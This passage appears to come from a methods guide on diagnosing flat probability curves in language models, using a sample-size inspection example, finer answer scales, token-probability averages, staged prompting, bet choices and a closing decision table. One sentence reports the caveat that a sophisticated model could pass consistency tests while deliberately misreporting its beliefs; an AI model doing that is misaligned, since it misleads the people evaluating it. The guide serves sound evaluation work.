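| | Flat curve: 10% defective; 50, 100, 500 items | Control: 1% defective; 50, 100, 500 items | One item, 10% defective | "No item is defective": 50 items, 10% defective |
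|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 99%, 99%, 99% | 40%, 63%, 99% | 10% | 1% |
| Ignores the sample size | 99%, 99%, 99% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 99% | 1% |
| Gives a stock answer | 99%, 99%, 99% | 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | 99% |

If the stated probability in the control changes as expected, the model can use the sample size and the test can detect it. If it stays flat, the model may be insensitive to the sample size, or the answer format may be hiding the change. The remaining tests help distinguish these two explanations.

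Testing extreme values next shows whether the curve is flat everywhere or only over the range already tested. At a defect rate of 10%, the correct answers for one, three and seven items are 10%, 27% and 52%. A model that still answers 99% for one item is ignoring the sample size, even if its answers changed in the control. It may use the sample size only when defects are rare.

Testing a narrow range of values can hide a model's sensitivity to a number. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) measured how often 30 models chose a long-term option as the stated time horizon changed. Claude models chose it 0% to 3% of the time for every horizon under ten years and 99% of the time at ten years. A test that stopped at five years would have suggested that these models ignored the horizon. The paper attributes the jump to a simple cutoff, with anything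 under ten years counting as short-term, rather than to reasoning about what could be achieved in the time. So a jump at an extreme value shows that the number has some effect, but the tester needs values in between to see whether the effect is gradual.

Asking the model about the negated claim, "No item is defective", reveals stock answers. With 50 items and a defect rate of 10%, the negated claim has a probability of 0.5%. A model that gives 99% to both the claim and its negation is not responding to the content of the claim. But a model that answers 50% to everything passes this test, because the two answers add up to 100%. A model that ignores the sample size also passes if it has learned the general pattern that inspections of bad batches find defects.

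If the answers are near an end of the scale, the next step is to ask for them on a finer scale, such as the chance that the claim is false, written as "1 in N". If the answers change from 1 in 200 for 50 items to 1 in 40,000 for 100, which is about right, the model was using the sample size all along, and whole percentages hid it. If the answer is 1 in 100 both times, the model correctly treats the claim as nearly certain but doesn't distinguish between degrees of near certainty. This is precise enough for most users, but not for someone who inspects a million batches.

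The tester should run the positive control again in the new format, because changing the format can disrupt the task. When Cacioli replaced the 0–100 scale with ten verbal classes, accuracy fell below 5% for five of the seven models. If a similar failure occurs, a flat curve in the new format would show only that the prompt had disrupted the task.

### Looking behind the written number

If the control is still flat and the model is open, the tester can average the possible answers, weighted by their token probabilities. This average can change even when the model writes the same figure in every run. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used this method for models' ratings of their own moods, not for probabilities. Their scale ran from 0 to 9, which is convenient because each answer is a single token.

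Other internal signals can also be more informative than the written figure. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on small models' internal activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.6 to 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. The models' stated confidence on the same questions was close to chance. A flat curve from such a model may mean that the model has the information internally but doesn't express it in the written number, which is still a failure for a user who sees only that number.

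The tester has to read the tokens that state the probability, not the tokens that name the event. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, call a model's probabilities for the event tokens its "revealed belief". They gave twelve open models sentences such as "The die lands on face" and recorded the next-token probabilities. The models could state that each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6, but their next-token probabilities strongly favored 1. If a tester varied the number of faces, a model's stated probability could change correctly while its sentence completions still favored 1.

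Switching reasoning on is simpler and also works with closed models. If the model's answers to the control are flat when it responds immediately but are 40%, 63% and 99% when it reasons first, only the immediate estimate is insensitive. Someone who uses the model with reasoning on needn't worry about it. If the answers stay flat with reasoning, the written reasoning may show why. A model that never mentions the sample size has probably overlooked it, while one that correctly calculates 63% and then writes "95%" has failed to use its result in the answer. The tester should treat the written reasoning as a clue, since it may leave things out.

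If reasoning doesn't help, the tester can ask the model to compute with the number. It is best to add help in stages:

1. "First state the defect rate and the number of items drawn." This checks whether the model has read the numbers.
2. "Use the defect rate and the number of items drawn to calculate the probability." This tells it which numbers matter.
3. "Calculate 1 − (1 − d)^k for these values." This leaves only arithmetic.

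The stage at which the curve begins to move shows where the model fails. A model that succeeds at the second stage can solve the whole problem but doesn't use the sample size unless prompted. One that succeeds only at the third stage needs to be given the formula. The small-company question has no formula, so the tester could first ask how many months before the two-year mark the cash would run out. With six months of cash, the answer is 18. A model that answers correctly but still gives the company a 97% chance of survival has not used that answer in estimating the probability.

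A model told to use a number may change its answer simply because it was told to. To check for this, the tester can add "Take the price into account" to the prompt and vary the price. If the stated probability now follows the price, the model changes its answer for any number the prompt tells it to use, and movement at the second stage means less.

### A choice between bets

A model that writes the same probability every time might still make different decisions. In the last test, the model therefore makes a choice, and the prompt doesn't mention probabilities. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes how to construct such choices. The tester picks a threshold p* and offers a choice between a sure 100 and a prize of 100 / p* if the event happens. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the prize whenever the event's probability is above p*.

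With p* = 0.5, the model in the positive control chooses between $100 for certain and a bet that pays $200 if at least one item is defective. The bet is worth $79 on average with 50 items, $127 with 100 and $199 with 500, so the model should take the sure $100 at 50 items and the bet at 100 and 500.

Bets can also work near the ceiling. At a defect rate of 10%, the tester can offer a choice between $100 for certain and $100,000 if no item is defective, which corresponds to p* = 0.001. The bet is worth $515 on average with 50 items and less than $3 with 100. But a cautious person might refuse it at both sample sizes, since the prize is unlikely even with 50 items. A model that always takes the sure $100 may therefore understand how the sample size affects the odds but dislike risk.

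It therefore helps to present the same decision in several ways. Smolin and Wilder used three versions, all of which call for action when the probability is above 33.3%. The first stated that threshold, the second said that missing a real case counted as twice as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose results they plotted, switched close to the instructed threshold in each version. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet, so for those models a refusal to bet can't show that the stated probability was wrong.

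Decisions can contain information that the stated probability leaves out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 on four medical tasks. If the stated probability contained all the model's information about the disease, adding the diagnosis would not improve a prediction of who was ill, but it did in all 16 combinations of model and task. The improvement was mostly small. Adding the diagnosis lowered the average error by about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and by 15% for Llama.

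So a model's decisions can change with the prompt even when its stated probability stays flat, and the tester has to look at both. Conversely, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues which found that well-calibrated probabilities did not always lead to consistent actions. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that this problem has shrunk in the strongest models, at least for one-off decisions with clearly stated payoffs.

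Agreement between bets and stated probabilities is still limited evidence. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model which passes their tests behaves like some reasonable decision-maker who believes the stated probabilities, at least on the cases tested, but they note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting. When the curve is flat, the bets and probabilities may also agree simply because the model ignores the sample size in both. The bets therefore have to be run on the positive control, where the correct choice changes.

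### Decision table

The table applies the tests to a flat curve in the inspection example. The tester should read down and stop at the first row that fits. "Control" means the sample-size sweep at a defect rate of 1%. For claims without a formula, "knowledge" in the last column means only "a firm answer", since these tests don't show that such an answer is true.

| Results | Likely cause of the flat curve | Conclusion |
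|---|---|---|
| The flat curve came from a price sweep and stayed near 40%; the control rises from 40% to 99% | The price is irrelevant | Knowledge |
| The control rises, but one item at a 10% defect rate still gets 99% | The model uses the sample size only when defects are rare | Insensitivity at high defect rates |
| The control rises, and "1 in N" answers for "No item is defective" go from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 40,000 | The claim is nearly certain, and percentages hid the rest | Knowledge; plot the finer scale |
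| The control rises, but the "1 in N" answers don't change | The claim is nearly certain, and the model knows only that | Knowledge, accurate to about a percentage point |
| The control is flat, but a finer scale or the average over number tokens rises | Rounding or a low temperature | Measurement problem; change the format or settings and repeat |
| The control is flat, and the claim and its negation both get 99%, or both get 50% | A stock answer or a hedge | Insensitivity |
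| The control is flat in immediate answers but rises with reasoning | The immediate estimate ignores the sample size | Insensitivity without reasoning only; report two curves |
| The control is flat even with reasoning, but rises when the prompt says to use the sample size | The model can use the number but doesn't do so unprompted | Insensitivity in ordinary use |
| The control is flat, but choices between bets switch at the right sample size | The number affects decisions but not the stated probability | Insensitivity of the stated probability; don't use it to predict decisions |
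| The control is flat in every test | The model doesn't use the sample size | Insensitivity |
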